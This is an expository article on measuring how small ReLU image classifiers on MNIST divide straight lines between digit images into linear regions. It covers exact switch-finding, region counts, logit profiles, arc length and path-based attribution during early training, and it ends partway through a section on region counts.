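# Interpolating between inputs to study how small ReLU image classifiers form features early in training

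## ReLU classifiers, features and the idea of interpolating between inputs

To interpolate between inputs, a researcher feeds a neural network a series of blends of two inputs and records how its internal units and output change from one blend to the next. In an image classifier built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), the output along a straight line from one image to another is made up of straight segments, and its slope can change only where a unit turns on or off. Researchers can repeat the measurement on copies of the network saved during training to see how these segments form and whether units come to respond to strokes, loops and other patterns in the images.

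### A small classifier and its training

The usual test bed is MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. Sattelberg, Cavalieri and colleagues (2020) chose it for *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks* because it is relatively simple. Each image is 28 by 28 pixels, so the classifier takes in 784 brightness values and assigns the image to one of ten digits.

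A fully connected network does this in layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies every number from the previous layer by a separate weight, then adds the results and a constant called the bias. The sum is the unit's preactivation. A ReLU unit outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Layers of ReLU units between the pixels and the output are called hidden layers. The output layer has ten units without a ReLU. Their values, called logits, are scores for the ten digits, and the network's answer is the digit with the highest score. A typical example for images of this size, from Drexel University teaching material, has two hidden layers of 512 units each. It has 1,024 units that can be on or off, and 669,706 weights and biases. Research networks are often much smaller. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) shows the regions of a network with three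 hidden layers of 64 units each, and all the MNIST networks in its experiments classify 95 to 98% of test images correctly.

Training starts from random weights, called the initialization, which depend on the random seed. The network's predictions are then no better than guesses, according to the tutorial for PyTorch, a software library for building networks. The loss measures how wrong the predictions are. It is usually cross-entropy, which is calculated by converting the ten logits into probabilities and taking the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct digit. A network that gives every digit a probability of one tenth therefore has a loss of ln 10, about 2.30. In one gradient step, the training program takes a batch of images, computes how the loss would change with each weight and bias, and moves them all slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. An epoch is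 one pass through the training images, and a checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one point in training.

### Why the network is affine while no unit switches

Everything nonlinear in such a network comes from units turning on and off. The list of which hidden units are on and which are off for a given input is the activation pattern, and with the pattern fixed, very little is left to understand. *What training reveals about neural network complexity* (2021) makes this visible by replacing each ReLU with a matrix of zeros and ones. With two hidden layers the network is

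$$f(x) = W_3\,S_2(x)\,\big(W_2\,S_1(x)\,(W_1x + b_1) + b_2\big) + b_3 .$$

The matrices $W$ hold the weights and the vectors $b$ the biases. $S_1(x)$ and $S_2(x)$ have entries only on the diagonal, a 1 for each unit that is on and a 0 for each unit that is off, so multiplying by them does exactly what the ReLU does. Now let $x$ vary, but only so far that no unit switches. Then $S_1$ and $S_2$ are constants, and multiplying out gives

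$$f(x) = Ax + c, \qquad A = W_3S_2W_2S_1W_1, \qquad c = W_3S_2W_2S_1b_1 + W_3S_2b_2 + b_3 .$$

This is an affine function, a linear one plus a constant, though most papers just call it "linear". The matrix $A$ has one row per digit and one column per pixel, so each row can be viewed as an image. The image shows how much brightening each pixel would raise or lower that digit's logit while the pattern holds. Sattelberg and colleagues print such images for a handwritten 4.

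A linear region is a set of inputs that share one activation pattern. Its boundaries lie where a unit's preactivation is zero. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) describes how the boundary for a first-layer unit is a hyperplane, a flat surface that cuts the whole input space in two. Boundaries from later layers bend where they meet boundaries from earlier ones, and together they divide the space into flat-sided blocks, or polytopes.

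*Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) uses "activation region" for a set of inputs that share one activation pattern, and "linear region" for a connected set on which the network's slope never jumps. The two mostly coincide, but they differ when, for instance, a whole layer is off and many different patterns produce the same constant output. The paper also proves that each activation region is convex, so a straight line between two inputs can pass through it only once. Along that line, a single unit deep in the network may turn on, off and on again, but the complete pattern does not return after it changes.

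A toy network from Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, shows the whole idea with two units and two inputs. The inputs are a loan applicant's age and income in thousands of dollars, and the preactivations are

$$-1.7\cdot\text{age} + \text{income} + 3 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 2\cdot\text{age} - 1.3\cdot\text{income} + 3 .$$

Along the straight line from a 20-year-old earning 30 to a 30-year-old earning 50, one unit's preactivation rises from −1 to 2 and the other's falls from 4 to −2, both at a constant rate. The first unit therefore turns on a third of the way along, and the second turns off at two thirds. This divides the line into three pieces, with the patterns off/on, on/on and on/off, and the network is affine on each. A line between two digit images works the same way with 784 coordinates instead of two, except that the preactivation of a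 unit in a deeper layer changes at a constant rate only until a unit in an earlier layer switches.

### Three things "feature" can mean

People mostly make these measurements to do mechanistic interpretability, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines as the study of a model's internal computations in relation to its behaviour. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes the work as breaking the network into parts, forming a hypothesis about what each part does, and testing that hypothesis.

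The parts are supposed to carry features. A feature is, roughly, a property of the input that the network represents and uses. A closed loop in the upper half of the image might be one, since it helps to tell a 9 from a 7. The network represents the loop if something inside the network varies with it, and uses the loop if changing that something would change the logits. Barez and colleagues require both conditions in their definition. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, require neither. They count any subspace of the network's internal representation as a feature, and further evidence is needed to show whether it means anything. Two researchers can therefore report "a feature" on quite different grounds, and Sharkey and colleagues concede that there is still no satisfying formal definition.

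Researchers also disagree about where in the network to look for features. The oldest candidate is the single unit. A unit suits an interpolation study well because it switches on or off at a definite point between the two images, and in the first layer its 784 weights can be drawn as an image. But many units are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. Black and colleagues show a unit in InceptionV1, a classifier of photographs, that responds to both dog noses and metal poles.

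This is why researchers moved to describing features as directions. A direction is a weighted combination of the units in a layer, say unit 12 plus half of unit 40 minus unit 7, and the strength of the feature is the value of that combination. If features can share units, a layer can hold more features than it has units. In a ReLU network, though, the direction of the activations does not by itself determine the output. When Black and colleagues scaled up the hidden activations for a picture of a cougar without altering their direction, the network's answer changed to cheetah. In a purely linear network, scaling would not have changed the ranking of the classes. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) also notes that the feature directions that current methods recover are not a unique decomposition of a network's activity, so the data do not settle which directions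 to use.

Black and colleagues propose describing the network by its linear regions, or by groups of neighbouring regions with similar affine maps. All inputs in one region go through the same $A$ and $c$, so it captures the nonlinearity completely. They acknowledge that the enormous number of regions makes this description far harder to reason about, and whether the completeness is worth the difficulty is still disputed.

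A path between two images can provide evidence about all three candidates, but its switches directly describe only units and regions. To study a direction, a researcher must first identify one and then track its value along the path. A switch alone also does not establish a feature. If a unit turns on halfway between a 3 and an 8, it may be responding to the closing of the loops, the total amount of ink, or the fading of a stroke that only this 3 has.

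### The study in outline

The basic design has five steps.

1. Choose two images from the data, for example a 3 and an 8. One pair tells very little, so a real study needs many, some with the same label and some with different ones.
2. Blend them pixel by pixel: $x(t) = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,x_1$, with $t$ running from 0 to 1. At $t = 0.25$ every pixel has three quarters of its value from the starting image. The blend at the midpoint looks like a double exposure, which is worth remembering when interpreting what the network does there.
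3. Along the path, record the preactivation of every hidden unit and all ten logits. This yields the positions of the switches, and a curve of each logit against $t$, its logit profile.
4. Do the same, with the same pairs, at many checkpoints, including the initialization.
5. Compare. Some switches will have moved, others will have appeared or vanished, and the question is whether the changes recur with other seeds and whether they differ from those on paths where the supposed feature plays no part.

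Some existing work uses a different design. In their study of MNIST networks, Hanin and Rolnick ran each line through one training image and the origin, the input whose pixels are all zero. Such lines are good for counting regions but can't be used to compare one digit with another.

The word "interpolation" has two other uses in the same literature. Researchers interpolate between networks by blending two sets of weights and measuring the loss of each blended network on ordinary images. In the design above, the weights stay fixed within each checkpoint and only the image changes. A network is also said to "interpolate" its training data if it reproduces every label exactly, like a curve drawn through all the points on a graph. Reproducing those labels doesn't determine what the network does on blends of the training images.

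Small networks make it practical to repeat exact measurements many times. An algorithm can locate every switch on a line without sampling, even in larger networks, and Sotoudeh and Thakur report that their method often takes only seconds per line on networks with more than 60,000 units. But a study with ten seeds, thirty checkpoints and 1,000 pairs of images has 300,000 paths to measure, and at two seconds each that is about a week of computing, before counting the training runs. A network of 200 units takes much less computing to measure. It also takes little to train ten times, which *The Evolution of the Interplay Between Input Distributions and Linear Regions* (2023) did for networks with three hidden layers of 16, 32 or 64 units. Several seeds are needed to tell a regularity of training from an accident of one initialization. The drawback of small networks is that a result on MNIST may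 be peculiar to them and to easy images.

### Early training, counted in steps

Early training means the first steps and epochs, when most of the fall in loss occurs. Epochs alone are a poor measure of training progress because the number of gradient steps in each one depends on the batch size. With 60,000 images and batches of 64, one epoch of MNIST takes 938 steps. With a full batch, which Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* defines as the entire training set, one epoch is a single step. A feature that appears by the fifth epoch has therefore had 4,690 updates to form with batches of 64, but only five with full batches. Dive into Deep Learning's *Stochastic and Minibatch Gradient Descent* calculates that training a large photograph classifier for 90 epochs in batches of 256 takes 450,000 updates, and that the same number of full-batch updates would take 450,000 epochs.

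*The Early Phase of Neural Network Training* (2020) follows ResNet-20, a 20-layer image classifier, through training at 400 steps per epoch. The weights change substantially within the first ten steps, when gradients are large and many weights change sign. Accuracy reaches 55% by the end of the first epoch and 91.5% by the end of training. A researcher who saved one checkpoint per epoch would therefore have no record of the network between its random initialization and 55% accuracy.

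In other studies, the "early phase" is much longer. *Enlightenment Period Improving DNN Performance* (2025) lists earlier studies on CIFAR, a standard set of small colour photographs, with early phases lasting from 10 to 100 epochs. These studies were timing different things, such as how long regularization (a constraint on the weights during training) still makes a difference, so their figures do not really contradict one another. The figures also don't show when a unit's switches settle. Measuring that requires closely spaced checkpoints at the very start of training. Saving at steps 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on produces only eleven copies of the network in the first MNIST epoch at batch size 64.

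## How a network is measured along the line between two images

Along the line $x(t) = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,x_1$ between two images, the hidden units of a ReLU network switch on or off at only finitely many points. Locating all these points and recording the network's state at each one gives a complete account of what the network computes on the line. The points can be found by solving linear equations, one layer at a time. A network with two input pixels and four hidden units is enough to illustrate the procedure and to show that similar-sounding measurements can give different results.

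### Finding every switch

In this example $x_1$ and $x_2$ stand for the two pixels, not for images. The path runs from the input (1, 0), with only the first pixel lit, to (0, 1), with only the second lit, so $x(t) = (1-t,\ t)$. Three hidden units have the preactivations

$$z_1 = x_1 - x_2, \qquad z_2 = x_2 - 0.25, \qquad z_3 = x_1 + x_2 - 0.5 .$$

Their values after the ReLU are $h_1$, $h_2$ and $h_3$, and the network's output is $y = -2h_1 + 3h_2 + h_3$. The network assigns the input to class A if $y$ is negative and to class B if $y$ is positive.

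Along a straight line every first-layer preactivation changes at a constant rate, so its values at the two ends are all that the calculation needs. If they have opposite signs, the unit switches at

$$t^* = \frac{z(0)}{z(0) - z(1)} .$$

The first unit's preactivation goes from 1 to −1, so the unit turns off at $t = 0.5$. The second goes from −0.25 to 0.75, so that unit turns on at $t = 0.25$. The third preactivation is 0.5 at both ends, and the unit stays on throughout.

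For a second-layer unit the rate is constant only between first-layer switches, so the researcher cuts the line at those switches. Within each piece the same formula works with the ends of the piece, $a$ and $b$, in place of the ends of the line:

$$t^* = a + (b-a)\,\frac{z(a)}{z(a) - z(b)} .$$

The researcher then cuts the pieces at the new switches and moves on to the next layer.

Suppose the network also has a separate second-layer unit with the preactivation $z_4 = h_1 + h_2 - 0.4$ and no connection to $y$. At the cut points 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 1, its preactivation is 0.6, 0.1, −0.15 and 0.35. The sign changes in the second and third pieces, and the formula gives the switches at $t = 0.35$ and $t = 0.65$. A program that solves for a zero in each piece must discard any solution that lies outside that piece. For example, $z_4$ equals $0.6 - 2t$ in the first piece, which would reach zero at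 $t = 0.3$, but the piece ends at 0.25.

The whole path then looks like this:

| Stretch of $t$ | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $h_3$ | $h_4$ | Slope of $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | on | off | on | on | 4 |
| 0.25 to 0.35 | on | on | on | on | 7 |
| 0.35 to 0.5 | on | on | on | off | 7 |
| 0.5 to 0.65 | off | on | on | off | 3 |
| 0.65 to 1 | off | on | on | on | 3 |

Sotoudeh and Thakur call this algorithm ExactLine and prove that it works for any number of layers. Convolutional layers are affine and need no special treatment. Max-pooling layers, which pass on only the largest value in each small window, need extra cuts where a different value becomes the largest. On very large photograph classifiers, these cuts raise the running time above an hour. Hanin and Rolnick used the same layer-by-layer construction to count the regions in their MNIST networks.

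The maximum number of pieces grows quickly with depth. With two hidden layers of 64 units, the first layer cuts the line into at most 65 pieces, and each second-layer unit can switch once in each of them, for a maximum of $65^2 = 4{,}225$ pieces. Real networks have far fewer. According to Sotoudeh and Thakur, most units keep the same state along the whole line, and the counts that Hanin and Rolnick measured during training stay close to the number of units.

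Rounding errors shift the switches slightly, which rarely matters, but preactivations that are exactly zero can matter more. In *Affine Geometry of Gaussian ReLU Networks via Conditional Kac-Rice Formulas*, Özkan and Hirsch (2026) count a switch only where the preactivation changes sign, so a unit whose preactivation touches zero and turns back does not add one. If a network starts training with all its biases at zero, every preactivation on a line from the all-black image is initially proportional to $t$, so no unit can switch after $t = 0$. Hanin and Rolnick gave their networks tiny random biases to stop the regions from collapsing like this at initialization.

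### What a grid of samples can miss

An easier alternative is to run the network on, say, 50 evenly spaced blends and look for units whose state differs between neighbours. This detects a unit only if it switches an odd number of times between two neighbouring samples. In the example, if the samples are at 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, the fourth unit is on at all of them, so a researcher would conclude that it never switches and would report two switches instead of four. A spacing of 0.1 would detect all four, but we know that only because we already know where the switches are. No spacing is safe for every network, because a unit can turn off and on again within an arbitrarily short stretch.

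Sotoudeh and Thakur applied the exact method to a network that advises aircraft how to avoid collisions. As they varied the distance to an oncoming plane, they found a stretch where the network recommended a strong left turn, within a range where it otherwise recommended a weak one. This stretch did not appear in the sampled plot because it fell between the samples of a standard grid.

Grids also make checkpoints harder to compare. If a unit is off for a very short stretch of the line at step 100 and a slightly longer one at step 200, the stretch may fall between grid points at the first checkpoint and contain one at the second. Two switches then seem to have appeared, when two existing ones have only moved apart. Switches that move by less than the grid spacing may seem not to have moved at all. The exact method is worth the small extra effort because a study of early training is largely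 about when switches appear and how far they move.

Sampling is still the practical choice for curved paths. *On the Expressive Power of Deep Neural Networks* (Raghu, Poole and colleagues, 2017) used circular arcs between MNIST images, $x(t) = \cos(\pi t/2)\,x_0 + \sin(\pi t/2)\,x_1$. On an arc, even a first-layer unit can switch twice, and the simple formula for $t^*$ no longer applies.

### Counting switches and comparing patterns

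The switch count of a path is the total number of switches on it across all hidden units. In the example it is four. The Hamming distance between two activation patterns is the number of units whose state differs between them. The pattern is on, off, on, on at the start and off, on, on, on at the end, so the Hamming distance is two. The two measures differ because the fourth unit turns off and back on, which adds two to the switch count and nothing to the Hamming distance.

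The Hamming distance and the switch count suit different questions, so it is sensible to report both. The Hamming distance compares how the network processes the two real images and leaves out the blends between them. The switch count includes units that change state only for the blends, and some of those units may be reacting to two overlaid digits that together look like neither one. The switch count also tends to rise with the distance between the images, so Sotoudeh and Thakur divide their number of pieces by the length of the line.

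Gaines and Bi (2026), in *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks*, study a third quantity, the region-graph distance between two inputs. Each node in the graph is a linear region, and an edge joins two regions that share a face, so each step crosses one boundary and changes the state of one unit. The distance is the smallest number of steps from one input's region to the other's by any route, not just the straight line between the inputs.

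In the example, the shortest route first raises the second pixel to 1, passing through (1, 1), and then lowers the first pixel to 0. Along this route the second unit turns on, then the first turns off, and the fourth stays on throughout. The region-graph distance is therefore two, although the straight line crosses four boundaries. If the network's only input were $t$, no other route would exist. The five stretches in the table would form a chain, and the distance from the first to the last would be four, although their patterns would still differ in only two units. Gaines and Bi warn of this case. They argue that path length in the graph is a more suitable measure of how far apart two regions are than the Hamming distance, which some earlier work used, because a route may have to cross the same unit's boundary several times.

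The region-graph distance is at least the Hamming distance, because every unit whose state differs between the two images must switch at least once on any route. It is at most the switch count, because the straight line is one such route. In a network with a single hidden layer, no unit can switch twice on a straight line, so all three numbers are equal.

This ordering is useful because computing the exact region-graph distance takes a great deal of computation. Gaines and Bi enumerated every region of small networks. They found about 42,000 regions in a network with four inputs and two hidden layers of 16 units, and about 624,000 with four such layers. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, they examined only the last two hidden layers, using a 10-number internal representation as the input, and still had to end the search after 8 million regions. Enumerating the regions for a 784-pixel input is far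 less feasible, but the Hamming distance and the straight-line switch count still bound the exact distance from below and above. If the two are equal, they give the exact distance.

The longest distances between regions are short compared with the number of regions. In the network with 42,000 regions, the two most distant were about 41 steps apart. Gaines and Bi prove that this maximum, the diameter of the graph, is at most $(m+1)^\ell$ for $\ell$ hidden layers of at most $m$ units, however many inputs the network has. This is also the worst-case number of pieces on a line, and the two are related because a straight line can join any two regions.

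### Reading the output

In the example, the logit profile (the curve of $y$ against $t$) starts at −1.5, rises to −0.5 at $t = 0.25$ and to 1.25 at $t = 0.5$, and ends at 2.75, with straight segments in between. A researcher can reproduce the profile exactly by storing only the logits at the ends and at each switch. This doesn't work for probabilities, because converting logits to probabilities bends the curve everywhere.

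A single logit can mislead, since adding the same amount to all ten logits does not change the network's predictions. For a path from a 3 to an 8, it is usually better to plot the difference between the logits for 8 and 3. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018) deal with the same problem in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* by subtracting the average over all classes.

A class crossing is a point where the predicted class changes, which happens where two logits tie for the highest value. In the example, it is the point where $y = 0$. Between 0.25 and 0.5 the output is $7t - 2.25$, so the crossing is at $t = 9/28$, or about 0.32. This point is inside a linear piece, where no unit switches, so checking only the switch points would miss it. With ten digits, a path may have several crossings. For example, a line from a 3 to an 8 can pass through a stretch classified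 as 5. Checking each linear piece for points where one logit overtakes another is enough to find all the crossings.

A kink is a point where the slope of the output changes. The slope in the example goes from 4 to 7 at $t = 0.25$ and from 7 to 3 at $t = 0.5$, so there are two kinks for four switches. Özkan and Hirsch give the rule that connects them. When one unit switches, the jump in the output's slope is

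$$\text{jump in slope of } y = \frac{\partial y}{\partial h} \times \text{jump in slope of } h ,$$

where $\partial y/\partial h$ is how much the output would change per unit of change in $h$, with every later unit held in its current state. When the first unit turns off, the slope of $h_1$ goes from −2 to 0. Its weight in the output is −2, so the output's slope jumps by −4.

A switch leaves no kink if $\partial y/\partial h$ is zero. This can happen because every route from the unit to the output is blocked, either by later units that are off or, as with $h_4$ here, by a missing connection. It can also happen because the routes are open but their effects cancel. Kinks can disappear, too, when two units switch at the same point. If one unit has preactivation $z$ and another has $-z$, and the output is the first unit's activation minus the second's, then the output is $z$ and has no kink where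 they switch.

These cases are rare in practice. Özkan and Hirsch show that with random Gaussian weights exact cancellation has probability zero, so a switch can produce no kink only if a whole later layer is off. For a layer of 64 units, the chance of that at any given input is $2^{-64}$. This result isn't guaranteed for trained networks, but they checked 159,100 lines in networks that classify breast tumours, and the number of kinks equalled the number of switches on 159,094 of them. The other six were all in one network, where the slope changed by too little for their test to detect. So in a small fully connected classifier with one output, the two counts should almost always agree, and a large gap more likely means an error in the code or a layer with most of its units off. With ten logits, a kink may appear in only some of them, and a unit with the same weight to every logit bends all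 ten curves but not the differences between them.

Neither count measures how sharply the output bends. A profile with 100 tiny kinks may be closer to straight than one with three large kinks. Sotoudeh and Thakur measured how much the gradient changes on lines from a test image to an adversarial copy, which has small alterations that make the network misclassify it. They compared the gradient at the original image with the gradient in every later piece, weighted by the length of the piece. The average difference was more than 250%, so the gradient changed substantially along these lines.

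### Arc length in a hidden layer

As $t$ goes from 0 to 1, the outputs of a hidden layer trace a path of their own, with one coordinate per unit. Raghu and colleagues measure its arc length,

$$\ell = \int_0^1 \left\lVert \frac{dh}{dt} \right\rVert dt .$$

For a straight line between images, the length of the hidden path is the sum of the distances between the layer's outputs at consecutive cut points. In the example, the first layer's outputs $(h_1, h_2, h_3)$ go from (1, 0, 0.5) to (0.5, 0, 0.5), then to (0, 0.25, 0.5), and end at (0, 0.75, 0.5). The three distances are 0.5, 0.56 and 0.5, for a total of 1.56. The direct distance between the two end points is 1.25, so the hidden path is about 25% longer than a straight line. The ratio of path length to direct distance is 1 if the hidden path is straight and never turns back, and it grows as the path bends or reverses.

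Unlike the switch count, arc length depends on the scale of a layer's weights and biases. Doubling all the weights and biases in one hidden layer and halving the weights that lead out of it leaves the network's function and the positions of its switches unchanged, but doubles the arc length in that layer. Training usually changes the size of the weights, so a rising arc length may mean only that they have grown. Dividing arc length by the direct distance removes the effect of scaling the whole layer, but not of scaling some units more than others. Raghu and colleagues found that arc length grew exponentially with depth in random networks, at a rate that depended on the size of the initial weights, so comparing raw lengths between layers makes little sense.

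### Dividing an output change among the units

The output in the example rises by 4.25 from one end to the other. Since $y$ is a weighted sum of $h_1$, $h_2$ and $h_3$, this rise can be divided among the three units. The first unit falls from 1 to 0 with weight −2 and contributes 2. The second rises from 0 to 0.75 with weight 3 and contributes 2.25. The third does not change, so it contributes 0.

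In deeper networks a unit's effect on the output changes along the path as later units switch, so there is no single weight to multiply by. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, solved the corresponding problem for pixels with a method called integrated gradients. It multiplies the total change in each pixel, $\Delta_i$, by the average effect of that pixel on the output along the line:

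$$\mathrm{IG}_i = \Delta_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i}\big(x(t)\big)\,dt .$$

The contributions of all the pixels add up to the change in the output, a property called completeness. Researchers usually start the line from a black image, but they can use any starting image.

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, extended this to hidden units and called the result conductance. Shrikumar and colleagues then showed that conductance is the same as applying integrated gradients to the path traced in the hidden layer. For a ReLU network cut at its switches it becomes a finite sum over the pieces,

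$$C_u = \sum_k \left(\frac{\partial y}{\partial h_u}\right)_{\!k} \big[\,h_u(t_{k+1}) - h_u(t_k)\,\big] ,$$

where $k$ numbers the pieces. The sum is exact because the gradient is constant within each piece. The contributions in any one layer again add up to the whole change, and *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) points out that the same calculation also works for a group of units.

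Taking $h_4$ as the output shows what the sum does. It falls from 0.6 to 0.35, a change of −0.25. Both of its incoming weights are 1, so multiplying each weight by the total change in each unit would give −1 for $h_1$ and +0.75 for $h_2$. But $h_4$ is off between 0.35 and 0.65 along the line, where $h_1$ falls by 0.3 and $h_2$ rises by 0.3 without affecting it. Leaving these changes out gives −0.7 and +0.45. Both pairs add up to −0.25, but only the second accounts for where $h_4$ is on.

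The gradient at one end of the path is a poor substitute for the sum. At $t = 1$ the first unit is off, so a small change to the image has no effect through it, and the gradient there does not include the 2 that the unit contributed to the output earlier on the path.

A coarse grid can also give inaccurate averages of the gradient along the line. The problem is less severe than with counting switches, because an average, unlike a count, can be accurate even if the samples skip most of the pieces. On three CIFAR-10 classifiers, Sotoudeh and Thakur found that integrated gradients with the usual number of samples had average errors of about 25 to 45%. A line from the black image to a test image had on average between about 2,600 and 14,000 pieces, depending on the network. But with the trapezoidal rule, which averages the gradients at neighbouring samples, 92 to 223 samples were enough on average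 to come within 5% of the exact answer, excluding images that needed more than 1,000.

### How far to trust the division

For the same network and end points, the way the total is divided among the pixels depends on the path. In the example, the straight line gives all 4.25 to the second pixel and nothing to the first, whose positive and negative effects happen to cancel. A path through (1, 1) gives 5.25 to the second pixel and −1 to the first, while a path through (0, 0) gives 2.75 to the second and 1.5 to the first.

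Sundararajan and colleagues argue for the straight line because it is the only path that always gives two pixels the same credit when they have the same role in the function and the same values at both ends. Later papers derived the method from other sets of requirements. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) accepts that these derivations strengthen the case for the method, but notes that each one fixes the path and the type of attribution in advance. That seems right, and it means that the mathematics alone can't show that a pixel's credit reflects the network rather than the choice of path.

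The contribution of a unit in the last hidden layer is the same for every route between the two images. Each of these units has a fixed weight to the output, so its contribution is that weight times the change in its activation from one end to the other. In the example, the contributions are 2, 2.25 and 0 on all three routes. Contributions in earlier layers do depend on the route, because different routes switch different later units on or off.

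The gradient of a ReLU network also may not exist along a path, as *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) notes. For example, $z_1$ is zero everywhere on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), so the whole line lies on a boundary and there is no single gradient to integrate. This is very unlikely to happen on a line between two real images in a network with random weights.

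Dhamdhere and colleagues tested whether a unit's contribution predicts the effect of interfering with it. Using 100 photographs, they removed convolutional filters (groups of units that share weights) one at a time from a large classifier. A filter's conductance had a correlation of 0.79 with the drop in the score. Gradient times activation, a simpler measure taken at the image itself, had a correlation of 0.92, though they argue that removing single filters artificially favours it.

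Shrikumar and colleagues ran a related test on an MNIST network. They took the 10% of units in a layer whose values differed most from those for a black image, reset them to the black-image values, and compared the change in the output with the sum of the units' contributions. DeepLIFT, a faster method that compares the two end states without following the path between them, had errors 8% smaller than those of conductance in the first convolutional layer and 43% smaller in the second. Contributions along a path correctly account for the change in output along that path, but they only roughly predict the effect of an intervention.

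### A unit that the path leaves unchanged

The third unit affects the classification even though it gets a contribution of zero. It is on along the whole path and adds a constant 0.5 to the output. Removing it would move the class crossing from 9/28 to 11/28 and change the predicted class of every blend between those two points.

The zero follows from the choice of path. The unit responds to the total brightness $x_1 + x_2$, which is always 1 on this path because one pixel brightens exactly as fast as the other dims. Dhamdhere and colleagues consider it a virtue of conductance that a unit whose value doesn't vary gets nothing, and I agree when the goal is to divide up a change. But a researcher can learn nothing from this path's measurements about what the unit responds to. A unit that computed $x_1 + x_2 - 0.5$ and one that always produced 0.5 would give identical measurements, with no switches,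 no kinks and no contribution.

Other paths do separate them. If either pixel alone is faded in from the black input (0, 0), the third unit turns on halfway. If both pixels fade in together, it turns on a quarter of the way along, as a unit with a threshold on total brightness should. The same problem can occur with digits. If two images contain equal amounts of ink, the total ink stays constant along the straight line between them, so a unit that responds only to total ink stays at one value. Adding more pairs would not help as long as the two images in each pair had equal ink.

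## How the number of linear regions changes during training

In measurements on MNIST, the number of linear regions along a straight line between two digits starts close to the number of units, falls a little in the first few hundred gradient steps, and then rises again. It never comes near the maximum. A single layer of 128 units can divide a line into at most 129 regions, but each extra layer can multiply that count, so a deep classifier could divide the line into thousands.

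### Where the expectation of exponential growth comes from

A ReLU network can reach the maximum number of linear regions. It can compute a sawtooth curve with $2^n$ teeth using only $3n+4$ units, so 34 units are enough for 1,024 teeth. But this construction is fragile, and such a network lost most of its complexity when Hanin and Rolnick added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to its weights and biases.

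Raghu and colleagues counted the switches on their arcs between MNIST images in fully connected networks with random weights, without any careful construction. The count grew exponentially with the number of layers and much more slowly with their width, and it depended on the size of the initial weights. They report the effect especially for tanh and hard-tanh units. A hard-tanh unit leaves values between −1 and 1 unchanged and sets values outside that range to the nearer limit, so it has two thresholds, while a ReLU has one.

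They explain the growth by arc length in the hidden layers, and prove that its expected value grows exponentially with depth if the random weights are large enough. A calculation for one ReLU layer shows where the growth comes from. Suppose the layers have $k$ units each and the weights have variance $\sigma_w^2/k$. If the input to a layer moves by a small step of length $\delta$, each unit's preactivation changes by a random amount with variance $\sigma_w^2\delta^2/k$. About half the units are on and pass the change along, so

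$$\text{mean squared step after the layer} = k\cdot\tfrac12\cdot\frac{\sigma_w^2\,\delta^2}{k} = \frac{\sigma_w^2}{2}\,\delta^2 .$$

The typical step keeps its length when $\sigma_w^2 = 2$, the usual choice for ReLU networks. If $\sigma_w^2 = 8$, its length doubles in every layer, so it is about a thousand times longer after ten layers.

In a hard-tanh network, a longer path also means more switches. The thresholds stay at −1 and 1 however large the weights are, so a preactivation that swings more widely crosses them more often. Raghu and colleagues prove this link for hard-tanh networks with large weights, and the number of switches they measured rose in proportion to the path's length.

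The link between path length and the number of switches does not hold for ReLU units. Their only threshold is at zero, so larger weights can lengthen the path without adding a switch.

### Why a line crosses so few regions

For random ReLU networks, Hanin and Rolnick prove that the average number of regions on a line segment grows in proportion to the length of the segment and the total number of units. The number of layers hardly matters. The proof works by asking how often one unit can switch. Let $s(t)$ be the unit's weighted sum at point $t$ on the path, before adding its bias $b$. The unit switches where $s(t) = -b$. If $\rho$ is the probability density of the bias, the expected number of switches is

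$$\mathbb{E}[\text{switches}] = \int_0^1 \mathbb{E}\Big[\,|s'(t)|\;\rho\big(-s(t)\big)\Big]\,dt .$$

How often a unit switches depends on how fast its weighted sum changes and how likely its bias is to lie exactly at the level the sum is passing. To switch many times, the unit needs a sum that swings repeatedly and a bias within the range of the swings. If the swings are small, the bias has to fall in a narrow range. Large swings require large slopes, but a sensible initialization keeps the slopes moderate.

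In their second study, Hanin and Rolnick explain why depth doesn't help. With $\sigma_w^2 = 2$, the slopes of the preactivations have the same variance in every layer, so on average a unit in the tenth layer should add as many regions as one in the first. Deep and shallow networks with the same number of units should therefore have about the same number of regions.

The two groups' results are therefore compatible, mainly because of the activation function. Raghu and colleagues saw exponential growth mainly with bounded units, whose thresholds stay fixed as the weights grow. The size of the weights affects arc length in any network but has little effect on the total number of regions in a ReLU network. When Hanin and Rolnick varied the initial weight scale in networks with two inputs, they all started with about 4,600 regions. The type of path matters least. The arc-length theorem excludes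 straight lines, but the linear-growth theorem covers any fixed curve, so switching from lines to arcs would not by itself restore exponential growth.

Raghu and colleagues also found that arc length increased during training on CIFAR-10 and MNIST, starting from $\sigma_w^2 = 2$. In the CIFAR-10 network, arc length did not grow exponentially with depth at initialization, but it came to do so during training. In a similar network, the weights grew in every layer. Batch normalization layers rescale each unit's preactivations using their average and spread over the current batch, and after a few hundred training steps these layers shortened the path. Growing weights alone can increase arc length, so these results don't show that the number of regions rose.

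### The dip in the first half epoch

Hanin and Rolnick trained fully connected networks of several sizes on MNIST at a learning rate of 0.001, using Adam, a version of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight. At each checkpoint, they directly counted the regions on their lines through the black image and a training image. They averaged the counts over six training runs with 100 lines each, and the runs differed little.

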